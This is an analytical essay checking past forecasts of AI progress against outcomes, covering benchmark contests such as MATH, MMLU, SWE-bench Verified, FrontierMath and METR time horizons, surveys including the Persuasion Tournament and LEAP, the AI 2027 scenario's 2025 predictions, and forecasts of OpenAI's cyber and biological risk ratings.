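The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same day were very similar but slightly higher. Steinhardt judged that the crowd had done slightly better than he had, since his larger miss was on MMLU, where his forecast was too low. The crowd's MATH forecast later got worse. Metaculus' *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* shows a median of 76.3% for June 2023, with a middle half from 70.7% to 79.5%. The outcome fell just below that range, which is a mild miss, since outcomes should fall outside the middle half about half the time.

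Hypermind's forecasters did well enough on MATH, where the result fell inside their range, but the MMLU result was again far outside their distribution. Their forecasts closed on 14 August 2022, about four weeks after Steinhardt published his, so they had more information than he did. Their July median for MMLU was 72.5%, below even the 74.2% one could expect from combining two published models.

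Hypermind's forecasts may have been too low partly because some participants never updated their old ones. It is unclear how many old forecasts were still counted, but they can't have been the majority, because the median forecast for the 2023 MATH score rose from 21% to 64.1% after the Minerva result. A participant also suspected that traders on Hypermind knew less about AI, and that showing the current best score next to each question led uninformed traders to forecast closer to that score.

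The same participant had known GPT-4's MMLU result many months before the public, so they stayed out of the MMLU question. Organisers can't be sure that everyone with inside knowledge does the same. But any insiders who took part would have pushed the forecasts up, and the forecasts were still too low, so inside knowledge could have made Hypermind's error on MMLU smaller but couldn't have caused it.

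### Good forecasts and good reasons

A forecaster can get close to an outcome through errors that cancel. Steinhardt checked for this by comparing the gains he had expected on MATH with his best guess at what had produced them. The new record came from a fine-tuned version of GPT-4. All figures are in percentage points:

| Source of improvement | Expected in 2022 | Estimated in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
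| Choosing better among a model's answers | 8, at most 25 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on more mathematics | about 5 | −1 |
| Better step-by-step reasoning | 3 to 5, at most 10 | 8 |
| Better balance of model size and data | 4 | 4 |
| A larger model | about 2 | 5 |
| More data for the larger model | not considered | 2 |

Steinhardt rated his reasoning "good but not great" because most of the sources he had listed did contribute. The table supports a harsher rating. He expected about 13 points from the first two sources, but they contributed −1. The other four contributed 19 points, about twice what he had expected from them. His forecast came close because these errors nearly cancelled out.

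The figures for 2023 are also guesses. Steinhardt could only infer them from earlier models, because OpenAI kept details of GPT-4 secret. They add up to 18 points, though the score rose by 19.3.

The zero in the first row depends on a contest rule. Minerva solved each problem many times and gave its most common answer. OpenAI's researchers found a better way of choosing an answer that added about 10 points, but they had trained it on problems that the rules reserved for testing. If that score had counted, the outcome would have been about 80%, near the 70th percentile of Steinhardt's forecast instead of the 41st. He would still have looked well calibrated, but he would have appeared to underestimate progress on both tests.

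His reasoning about MMLU was closer to what happened. He had expected general improvements in language models to matter more than work aimed at MMLU, and GPT-4 set the record without being fine-tuned for the test. But he underestimated the rate of progress. Scores had been rising by about 1.2 points a month, and he assumed that this would slow by a quarter. The best score instead rose by 18.9 points in a year, or about 1.6 points a month. His median was still close, partly because he had added the expected gains to his imaginary model's score of 74.2% instead of the real record of 67.5%.

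Steinhardt acknowledged that two good forecasts are a short track record. The two successes also weren't fully independent, because both record scores came from GPT-4. If OpenAI had released it four months later, both of his medians might have been too high.

### The 2024 and 2025 dates

Official results for the last two dates are hard to find. Metaculus used the same dates and rules as Hypermind, and in October 2025 it still listed its MATH question as closed and awaiting resolution. In November, it still listed its MMLU question, *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022), the same way.

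A separate question gives a usable figure for MATH. Barnett (2021), in *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset by 2025?*, asked for the best score before 1 January 2025, and the answer was 94.8%. OpenAI's o1 had reached about that level in September 2024. A best score can't fall, so 94.8% is also a minimum for June 2025, and the 69.6% of 2023 is a minimum for June 2024:

| Date | Hypermind forecast from 2021 | Outcome | Error in log-odds |
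|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% | +1.94 |
| June 2023 | 21% | 69.6% | +2.15 |
| June 2024 | 31% | at least 69.6% | at least +1.63 |
| June 2025 | 52% | at least 94.8% | at least +2.82 |

The forecast that Steinhardt had found surprisingly bold was therefore at least 43 percentage points too low. The odds of solving a problem were about 17 times what the forecast implied.

One question's result can safely settle another only if their rules match, and people disagreed about whether calculators were allowed on MATH. In August 2023 researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code. Some commenters argued that this shouldn't count, because a simple script can try a thousand candidate answers and the people tested for comparison had worked without calculators. Others replied that the question's text didn't exclude such tools. Steinhardt seems to have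 assumed that they were allowed, since his 2022 forecast gave about a 50% chance that someone would try a calculator if a large developer worked on mathematics. The commenters who wanted a ban said it came from a clarification on Barnett's question. If that question followed the stricter rule, its 94.8% result should count whether or not calculators were allowed.

The Metaculus crowd's longer-range forecasts were much better than Hypermind's, though the crowd made them a year later and had seen Minerva's results. In July 2022 its median forecast for MATH in June 2025 was 88%, which was too low by at least 6.8 percentage points, or 0.91 in log-odds. It expected 93% on MMLU. Leading models have since passed 90% on that test, so the forecast could not have been wrong by many percentage points.

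### The Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute put similar questions to a different group in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 80 superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accuracy, and 89 experts took part. Over four stages, they made forecasts, debated them and revised them. They were rewarded for being accurate and for writing arguments that made others more accurate. They could not change their answers after 31 October 2022.

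The first scores came in 2025. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports how much probability each group had given to what happened. QuALITY is a test of reading comprehension on long texts:

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
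| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

A probability for a score needs some explanation, because the chance of hitting any exact score is close to zero. The most plausible reading is that these are the probabilities of a score at least as high as the actual one:

probability of the outcome or better = 100% − percentile of the outcome

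The result on the invented benchmark fell at the 97th percentile of Ana's forecast, so she had given a 3% chance to a result at least that good. The MATH result fell at about the 79th percentile for the experts and the 91st for the superforecasters, which means they had given chances of about 21% and 9% to a result at least that good. The Olympiad figures are the probabilities given to a gold medal by July 2025.

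The figures are probably the probabilities forecasters gave to a result at least as high as the actual one, because 43.5% would be very high for a narrow band around the result. Low values would be normal for a narrow band, since even a good forecast spread evenly over 20 points gives only 5% to any one-point band. On the likelier reading, a well-calibrated forecaster would average about 50% over many questions, so the experts' 24.6% and the superforecasters' 9.7% both mean that progress was faster than expected. However, four related outcomes can't establish how badly calibrated either group was.

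The Olympiad result was the biggest surprise, and few people in 2022 would have had in mind the kind of model OpenAI used. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI said its experimental model had worked under the rules for human contestants, in two sessions of four and a half hours without tools or internet. OpenAI also said it had used general-purpose techniques instead of building a system for the Olympiad.

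In the first stage, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH score in 2024 was 55%, though Minerva reached 50.3% at around the time they were answering. The experts' first forecasts were much higher, perhaps only because they had heard about Minerva in time. The superforecasters later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the Hypermind contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. The superforecasters' final forecasts were still lower than the experts' on all four questions.

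General pessimism about technology doesn't explain this, because both groups were too optimistic about climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 per kilogram and the experts' was $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50.

### People against simple rules

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But the typical individual did not beat either of two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy a lot. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule and no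 evidence that it beat the trend rule.

The 38 questions covered nuclear weapons, bioweapons, renewable energy and carbon capture as well as AI, so the overall result doesn't show that simple rules beat people at forecasting AI. Many were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and a rule that predicts no change does well on both. The Forecasting Research Institute says this partly explains the rules' success. Its summary doesn't compare the rules with people on the AI questions alone.

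The no-change rule would have done badly on MATH. In October 2022 it would have predicted a score of 50.3% for 2024, while the experts' median forecast was 80%. The experts gave only a 21.4% chance to a score at least as high as the actual one, so the actual score was probably above 80%. If so, the rule would have been at least 30 points too low, and the experts much closer.

The trend rule is harder to judge, because the result depends on how someone draws the trend. A straight line at Steinhardt's 2.9 points a month passes 100%, an impossible score, in December 2023. A straight line in log-odds stays below 100%, but in 2022 it would have been based mostly on one jump from 7% to 50%.

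### Metaculus's AI progress tournament

A tournament on Metaculus covered several signs of AI progress besides benchmarks. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, funded it through a $121,124 contract with Hypermind, which ran the questions in parallel. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analyses the Metaculus forecasts on the 69 of 111 questions that had clear answers by June 2023. The questions had time horizons of between six months and more than six years.

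Prieto found no bias across all the questions together, because the outcomes were spread evenly over the forecasts' percentiles. Splitting the questions by subject showed that errors in opposite directions had cancelled out. Forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures, such as the market value of technology companies, but that could have been chance.

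Prieto doubts that the data can support the interpretation that AI improves surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its effects on the world lag behind. The questions on computing power were largely about the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations, not AI training. The number of new papers over six months may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

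The crowd was only slightly better than chance. Prieto used a logarithmic score that is higher for better forecasts and zero for a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible range. The average score was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all questions of this type on Metaculus, and about 30% of the forecasts scored below zero. Scores were no better on questions with more forecasters or on questions that resolved sooner.

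Other analyses of Metaculus are more favourable. Metaculus examined all 152 of its resolved AI questions and found that its forecasts clearly beat simple baselines, though they were less accurate than its forecasts on other subjects. An analysis from 2021 found weak signs that the crowd expected too much AI progress. Those results mix different kinds of question, so the crowd could still have consistently underestimated progress on benchmarks.

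When the tournament's forecasters were too optimistic, they tended to be far too optimistic. Outcomes fell below their 10th percentile more often than between their 10th and 50th, although the second range should contain four times as many. Most of these forecasts came due before or soon after the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they provide little evidence of how well people forecast once AI had wide public attention.

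## Annual surveys on agent and research benchmarks

Most of the contest questions came due before or soon after GPT-4's release, and they covered exams and image tests. Since late 2024, surveys have also asked about agent benchmarks and much harder mathematics. The 2025 survey by AI Digest and the AI Futures Project ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Its 421 respondents predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be on 31 December 2025. They could skip any question.

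The organisers found respondents through posts on X, a newsletter and personal networks, so the group was not a cross-section of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half of all respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Epoch AI thinks hardly anyone expected faster near-term progress than this group did.

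Even so, the group's forecasts were not too high overall. The last column of the table gives the coverage of the respondents' 80% intervals:

| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Outcome | Error | Error in log-odds | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | +0.03 | not applicable | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% (71.7% after o3) | 88% | 80.9% | −7.1 points | −0.55 | 87.0% |
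| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | +20 points | +1.03 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | +12.6 points | +0.57 | 85.8% |
| FrontierMath | 2% (24% after o3) | 40% | 40.7% | +0.7 points | +0.03 | 76.5% |

On the four benchmarks scored in percentages, the respondents' median forecasts missed by about 10 points on average. Predicting no change from the lower starting scores, an approach that was hard to beat in the Persuasion Tournament, would have missed by about 40 points. On SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, the respondents' medians were within four points of Pimpale and colleagues' trend forecasts for January 2026. On RE-Bench, the respondents did much better than the trend forecast.

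The respondents' only large miss was on Cybench, where they foresaw only about half of the progress, measured in log-odds, compared with about three-quarters on OSWorld. The best OSWorld agent scored just above the 72.4% that computer science students had managed on the original tasks. The median respondent had expected the best agent to close only three-quarters of the gap to the students' score.

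Intervals were optional, and only about 130 to 150 people gave a valid one for each benchmark. Across the benchmarks, 81% of the intervals contained the outcome, almost exactly the intended share. The OSWorld figure may be somewhat too high, because Epoch AI may have calculated it before correcting the outcome.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected them later. The second group was slightly more accurate, but the difference could easily be due to chance. A year of benchmark results therefore did little to show which group is right about when human-level machines will arrive.

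The respondents did worse at forecasting the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Their median forecast was $16 billion, but the outcome was $30.4 billion. Only 57.7% of their 80% intervals contained the outcome.

### Why forecasters missed on Cybench and SWE-bench Verified

A few dozen respondents explained their Cybench forecasts, and Epoch AI found two likely reasons for the miss. Some respondents based their forecasts on how hard the tasks seemed instead of extrapolating the existing trend. Others expected developers not to publish high scores, because a system that does well on hacking tasks would attract scrutiny, but Anthropic published the score that resolved the question.

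The survey also gave respondents a starting score that was too low. It listed the best Cybench result as 35% because the organisers didn't know that the US government's AI safety institute had already measured 45% for OpenAI's o1. If respondents had expected the same gain in log-odds from 45%, their median forecast would have been 71% instead of 62%, and the error would have fallen from 20 points to 11. Not everyone reasons from the current score this way, but the wrong starting score could account for nearly half of the error.

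Forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high. Respondents with high forecasts argued that reasoning models suit coding tasks, that developers were tuning their models to the benchmark, and that scores usually climb fast once they reach the steep part of an S-curve. Epoch AI considers all these arguments broadly correct and finds it slightly puzzling that the best score stopped at 80.9%.

The forecasts may have been too high partly because some respondents started from too high a score. OpenAI's 71.7% for o3 was the best of five attempts at each problem. AI Digest counts only single attempts, since a programmer at work can't check several solutions against the hidden tests and keep the one that passes. The best single-attempt score in December 2024 was about 62%. Someone who went from 71.7% to 88% expected a gain of 1.06 in log-odds. The same gain from 62% leads to 83%, close to the outcome.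 But other respondents started from 55%, which should have made their forecasts lower.

Respondents from the AI Futures Project did especially well on Cybench compared with others, helped by their general optimism about AI. They did worst on SWE-bench Verified or RE-Bench, where the same optimism led them to predict more progress than occurred. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who finished third overall, wrote on her blog Planned Obsolescence that she had overestimated progress on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath.

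### The o3 announcement as a natural experiment

OpenAI announced o3 around 20 December 2024, while the survey was still open. The leaderboard includes 138 people who answered before the announcement and 275 who answered after it. Comparing the two groups shows how one surprising result affected forecasts for the same date.

The effect was largest on FrontierMath, where o3 raised the best reported score from 2% to about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median of forecasts made before the o3 announcement was around 30% too low, and the median of those made after it was around 10% too high. These must be percentage points, because o3's score was already above the earlier median. The two medians were therefore roughly 11% and 51%, and the outcome was 40.7%. The overall median of 40% was so close partly because it combined forecasts that were far too low with others that were somewhat too high.

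Epoch AI calls this a slight over-reaction to o3. But the later forecasts were much better than the earlier ones, with the absolute error in log-odds falling from about 1.7 to 0.4. About half of the later group's overshoot could come from starting at OpenAI's score for o3 instead of Epoch AI's lower one. The best score rose 22 points in 2025 from Epoch AI's figure, close to the 27-point rise the later group expected from OpenAI's.

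The ranking of individual forecasters fits this pattern. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project came 41st of 413 overall but 8th of the 138 who answered before o3. So 33 of the 275 later respondents beat him (12%), compared with 7 of the earlier ones (5%). Different people answered at different times, and the later ones may have been more skilled. But the jump on FrontierMath is too large for a difference in skill to be the main explanation, and the Hypermind forecasters had raised their MATH forecasts just as sharply after Minerva.

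Some forecasts made after o3 were still far off. Metaculus asked the same question in *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), and in February 2025 its 15 forecasters had a median of 65.7%. The middle half of their forecast, from 52% to 78.5%, lay entirely above the outcome. A later copy of the question shows 42.4% from 22 forecasters, but by then they may have seen most of the year's results.

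The Epoch AI analyst who reviewed the survey made a similar mistake. In May 2025 he expected the best score to clearly exceed 50% by the end of the year and thought 75% was also a reasonable forecast. About a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could solve most graduate problems should have scored near 75%. He later concluded that these levels were a poor guide to how hard the problems are for AI systems, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

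The survey median's accuracy also depended on when new models came out. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) reported a best single-run score of 29% in mid-October. If the question had closed then, the median would have been 11 points too high. It came within a point of the outcome because the best score rose by almost 12 points in the last eleven weeks of the year. The October analysis gave some reason to expect this rise, since models had solved 57% of the problems at least once across all their runs.

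### How far the outcomes can be trusted

The RE-Bench forecast missed by only 0.03, but the outcome isn't known that precisely. The score of 1.13 is from Google's Gemini 3 Pro and covers only five of the seven tasks. The estimated highest achievable score ranges from 1.25 to 2.53 across tasks. It averages 1.82 over all seven, but could average anywhere from 1.54 to 2.03 over five, depending on which two were missing. Epoch AI also thinks that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro if someone had tested them, in which case the forecast was too low.

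Some respondents forecast scores above 1.82, and Epoch AI suspects from their written reasons that they hadn't considered this scale's maximum.

The July 2025 update to OSWorld makes it unclear how much of the rise from 24.5% to 72.6% reflects better agents. When Epoch AI corrected the outcome, the forecast error doubled from 6.3 to 12.6 points.

The Cybench outcome is more certain. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks Anthropic had set up, out of 40 in the benchmark. Even if the missing task counted as a failure, the score would be 80%, 18 points above the forecast.

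Later audits raised doubts about the two remaining benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI reported on 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up a sixth of the whole benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI had cited. A model can still pass a faulty test by chance or because it saw the original solution in training, and OpenAI found signs that models had seen some of the problems. But if a sixth of the problems could not be solved without such luck or prior exposure, the highest score a model could otherwise get was about 84%, below the median forecast of 88%. The forecasters' error would then come mostly from flaws in the benchmark rather than from misjudging AI progress.

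Epoch AI revised FrontierMath on 12 June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 123 corrected and 5 removed problems in the main set, which previously had 300. It doesn't give the number of problems on which errors had caused correct answers to be marked wrong. If this happened on a quarter of the 128 affected problems, the highest possible score in 2025 was about 89%, and the best model's score of 40.7% was 46% of that maximum.

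Faulty problems and untested models make the recorded scores too low, while training on the test problems makes them too high. Together, these errors could easily shift the score on any of these benchmarks by several points. That is enough to cast doubt on the near-perfect forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath, but not enough to explain the miss on Cybench.

### The predictions in AI 2027

The AI Futures Project also made its own benchmark predictions in *AI 2027* (April 2025), a detailed scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and become superintelligent during 2027. The project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the parts of the scenario set in 2025.

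The clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. The scenario predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The actual gain was a fifth of the predicted gain in percentage points and a sixth in log-odds. The best score was still below 85% at the end of the year, at least six months after the predicted date.

To combine such results, the AI Futures Project gave each prediction a pace:

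pace = actual speed of progress / predicted speed of progress

A gain that was predicted to take six months but took twelve would have a pace of 50%. The average pace across categories of prediction was roughly 65%. If progress continued at that rate, the transition from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which takes a year in the scenario, would last from late 2027 to mid-2029.

The 65% is an average by category. Averaging the 15 individual predictions instead gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The AI Futures Project prefers to average by category because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew as expected, and the group cares more about what AI systems can do with that power. This is reasonable, but the group chose the method after it knew the results.

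One prediction has two very different grades. METR's 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central trajectory from the group's April 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the graph that the group published with the scenario. The graph contained an error and showed faster growth than the model.

Outside the benchmarks, OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, about four months later than in the scenario. The group also graded its own written predictions and judged most of them on pace, including one that agents would be impressive but unreliable. Besides being self-graded, these predictions are easier to satisfy than numerical ones.

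Later estimates suggest that progress has since picked up in at least one area where it had lagged the forecast. The estimated speed-up of AI research from AI assistance was much smaller in 2025 than the scenario assumed, partly because the group lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping at the start. The scenario put the speed-up at 1.9 times by the end of 2026. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) lists Kokotajlo's estimate that AI doubles the speed of coding and a private estimate of 1.7 times for research labour. Neither measures quite the same thing as the scenario's figure, since faster coding speeds up research by less when computing power is scarce. METR's study found only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR suspected this was too low because enthusiastic users of AI were less willing to take part.

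### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The AI Digest respondents expected fast progress, so the experts whom governments usually consult may not forecast as well. The Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed such experts monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel, known as LEAP, whose 339 experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and technical staff of leading AI companies. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

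In late 2025, LEAP asked about LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The 2026 forecast was at least 19 percentage points (1.1 in log-odds) too low, and the 2030 forecast was reached about five years early.

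The benchmark's problems change every quarter. GPT-5.2's score is for the set from the third quarter of 2025, and models may score lower on later sets. The 2026 forecast would still be wrong, because the question counts the best score on any set, but the possibility of lower scores makes the five-year error a less certain measure of progress.

The set was also tiny: a reader of the institute's post pointed out that it had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved only one, for a total of three different problems. The experts' forecast of 14% was equivalent to about two problems. The 95% confidence interval for a score of five out of 15 is roughly 15% to 58%, which only just excludes their forecast.

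FrontierMath is a second check on the panel's forecasts. Murphy and colleagues report that the median expert expected a score of 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. Only 23% of experts had a median forecast of 90% or more on the main set, Tiers 1–3. The best score at the end of 2025 was 40.7%, but by June 2026 traders on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, gave a 99% chance that it would reach 80% within the year, in the market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?*

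By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the harder Tier 4, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. A model that strong almost certainly scores above 75% on the easier tiers, so the level the experts forecast for 2030 arrived about four years early. The June correction raised scores somewhat, since models no longer lost points because of the faulty answers, but it can't account for most of the rise.

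The panel's most recent benchmark forecast has not yet resolved, but it already looks too low. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, LEAP asked for the longest 80% time horizon that METR would report by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon METR had reported when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

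In doublings, that was 89% of the growth the median expert expected over the remaining eight months. The experts' forecast implied a doubling about every 216 days, close to the slow 207-day trend that METR's results had outpaced for more than a year. Even that slow trend, continued from Claude Mythos Preview, reaches an 8-hour horizon in February 2027. The median superforecaster expected that in 2028, the median expert in 2030 and the median member of the public in 2037.

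LEAP's experts have underestimated progress on all three benchmarks, while the AI Digest respondents were roughly right on average. The two groups forecast different benchmarks and dates, so their accuracy can't be compared directly, but the pattern fits the results of the Persuasion Tournament.

LEAP has also asked when AI systems will beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. The superforecasters' median answer was 2028, earlier than the experts' 2030 and the public's 2033. *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects to reading the early date as confidence in AI. It notes that many respondents expected an early win for reasons that have little to do with skill. For example, researchers test several AI systems every two weeks against a fixed human score from 2024, so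 one may eventually pass it by luck. The same applies to forecasts of the best score on any noisy test where developers enter many models.

### Forecasts for 2026

AI Digest's survey for 2026 stopped taking forecasts on 25 January and resolves at the end of the year, so none of its benchmark questions had resolved by early October. It includes a question on how fast METR's time horizons double and another on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from dozens of benchmarks into one number and can keep rising after scores on individual benchmarks approach their maximum.

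The Epoch Capabilities Index stood at 154 in January, and Cotra's median forecast for the end of 2026 was 169. In April, traders' odds on Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* implied a median of about 174. Epoch AI put GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September, two points below Cotra's forecast and about seven below the traders', with three months left. A single strong release could still close either gap. Epoch AI can also rescale the index, in which case the organisers may adjust the outcome to keep it comparable.

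The question about doubling times will be harder to settle. In March, the odds on Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* implied a median of 3.9 months. That lies between METR's estimates of 89 and 131 days, so whether the traders were too high or too low could depend on which years are included in the fit. METR also can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

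The same limit affects Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon for the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours. By early March she considered this forecast clearly too conservative, as she writes in *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026). In August she also checked ten predictions about specific tasks, five of which she had given an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and five a 20% chance. AI systems had already completed a Pokémon game and earned a perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, both of which she had expected. They had also proved enough new mathematics that she counted one of the unlikely predictions, a publishable paper, as met in spirit, although critics doubted that an AI system could write the paper unaided.

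Cotra estimated that AI systems were reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had predicted. The estimate is rough because two AI models did much of the grading and she had chosen tasks that were easy to specify, which also makes them easier for AI. Progress was fastest in mathematics. No AI system had come close to organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she attributes to poor reliability and judgement on long real-world projects.

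## Forecasts of cyber and biological capability evaluations

The 2025 survey also included questions on whether OpenAI's risk ratings for dangerous capabilities would rise by the end of the year. The questions used pre-safeguard ratings, which describe what a model could do for someone who got around its protections.

### OpenAI's risk ratings

Epoch AI gives the median probabilities and the outcomes. The last column is each forecast's contribution to the Brier score. The chemical and biological question also covered radiological and nuclear threats:

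| Risk area | Rise in question | Median probability | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes | 0.16 |
| Chemical and biological | Medium to high | 30% | Yes | 0.49 |
| Model autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes | 0.12 |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | Void | none |

The three squared errors average 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. The cybersecurity and autonomy forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, but the error in the chemical and biological forecast cancelled out that advantage.

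Three questions are too few to say much about the respondents' skill. Even if their probabilities had been exactly right, their expected score would have been 0.23, and the chance of three yes answers would have been 12% if the questions were independent. But the answers are probably linked, because one company rates the same models in every area and a generally stronger model tends to be stronger in all of them. If the answers were linked as closely as possible, the chance would have been 30%. The result is therefore only mildly surprising, and it counts as closer to one piece of evidence than three.

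The persuasion question could also have changed the result of the comparison. The average over four questions would have been 0.23 if the answer on persuasion had been no, and 0.28 if it had been yes.

### How the questions resolved

The framework that OpenAI adopted in April 2025, when it dropped persuasion, has three categories: biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

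By then, OpenAI's ratings had settled two of the survey's questions. According to AI Digest, Deep Research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, had reached medium on cybersecurity, and o3-mini, a small reasoning model, had reached medium on autonomy. Both ratings came within three months of the survey's closing date, though the questions gave OpenAI's models until the end of the year. Metaculus resolved its copies of both questions as yes.

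The chemical and biological question is harder to settle because OpenAI's new category no longer includes radiological and nuclear threats. In May 2025, AI Digest expected to resolve the question as ambiguous. Epoch AI's later review of the survey, written with AI Digest's help, listed it as a yes because GPT-5.2 seemed to meet the old definition of high risk. Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st*, a copy of the question, shows a 10% chance and no resolution.

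This decision strongly affects how accurate the forecasts look. The Brier score would have been 0.14 if the organisers had voided the question. If they had resolved it as no, it would have been 0.12, about half of what respondents would have got by answering 50%.

Under the old definition, a model was high risk if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or give someone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, enough help to create a threat. Epoch AI found that many respondents argued against the first possibility, and it thinks they were right. They underestimated how much models would help people without expertise.

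Forecasters can easily go wrong on a question like this by focusing on the more dramatic condition. Someone who gives the first condition a 5% chance and the second 35% should answer at least 35%.

### Precaution and measurement

A declared risk level can mean that tests showed a dangerous capability, or that the developer couldn't rule one out. Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* says that in 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 with extra protections because it couldn't rule out that they would help someone create biological weapons. Coulton reported in *OpenAI* (2025) that by December 2025 the company was planning as though new models could pose a high risk, though the announcement was mainly about cybersecurity.

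Counting precautionary high ratings as well as demonstrated capabilities can change the right forecast by a lot. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that tests will show a model crossing the line, and a further 30% chance that the tests will be inconclusive. If only a demonstrated capability counts, the forecaster should answer 15%. If precautionary ratings also count, and the developer will declare a high level whenever it is unsure, the answer is 45%. The survey question was whether OpenAI would report a high score, which left it unclear whether a precautionary rating counted. The median answer of 30% could have been too high if only demonstrated capabilities counted, and too low if precautionary ratings did too.

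Precaution also makes results look early, because a developer that acts on suspicion will declare a level sooner than one that waits for proof, even if their models are identical. A yes in 2025 therefore shows that OpenAI became worried sooner than most respondents expected, but it doesn't show that its models could already do what the definition describes. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a laboratory trial with novices, found only a modest benefit from models of that period, though GPT-5.2 came later.

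When OpenAI released Deep Research, it wrote that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that it expected them to gain this ability in the near future. This forecast was a better guide than the survey median of 30%, though OpenAI had the advantage of seeing its unreleased models. But the company gave no date or probability, and it decided for itself when the prediction had come true.

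### The virology forecast

Experts made a much larger error on a test that researchers could score. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025. Twenty-seven of the experts had experience in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

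The survey mainly concerned the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, which the median expert put at 0.3%. Respondents also said how each of thirteen possible AI capabilities, including success on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), would change that risk. They forecast when AI would outperform the best of five teams of virologists on the VCT.

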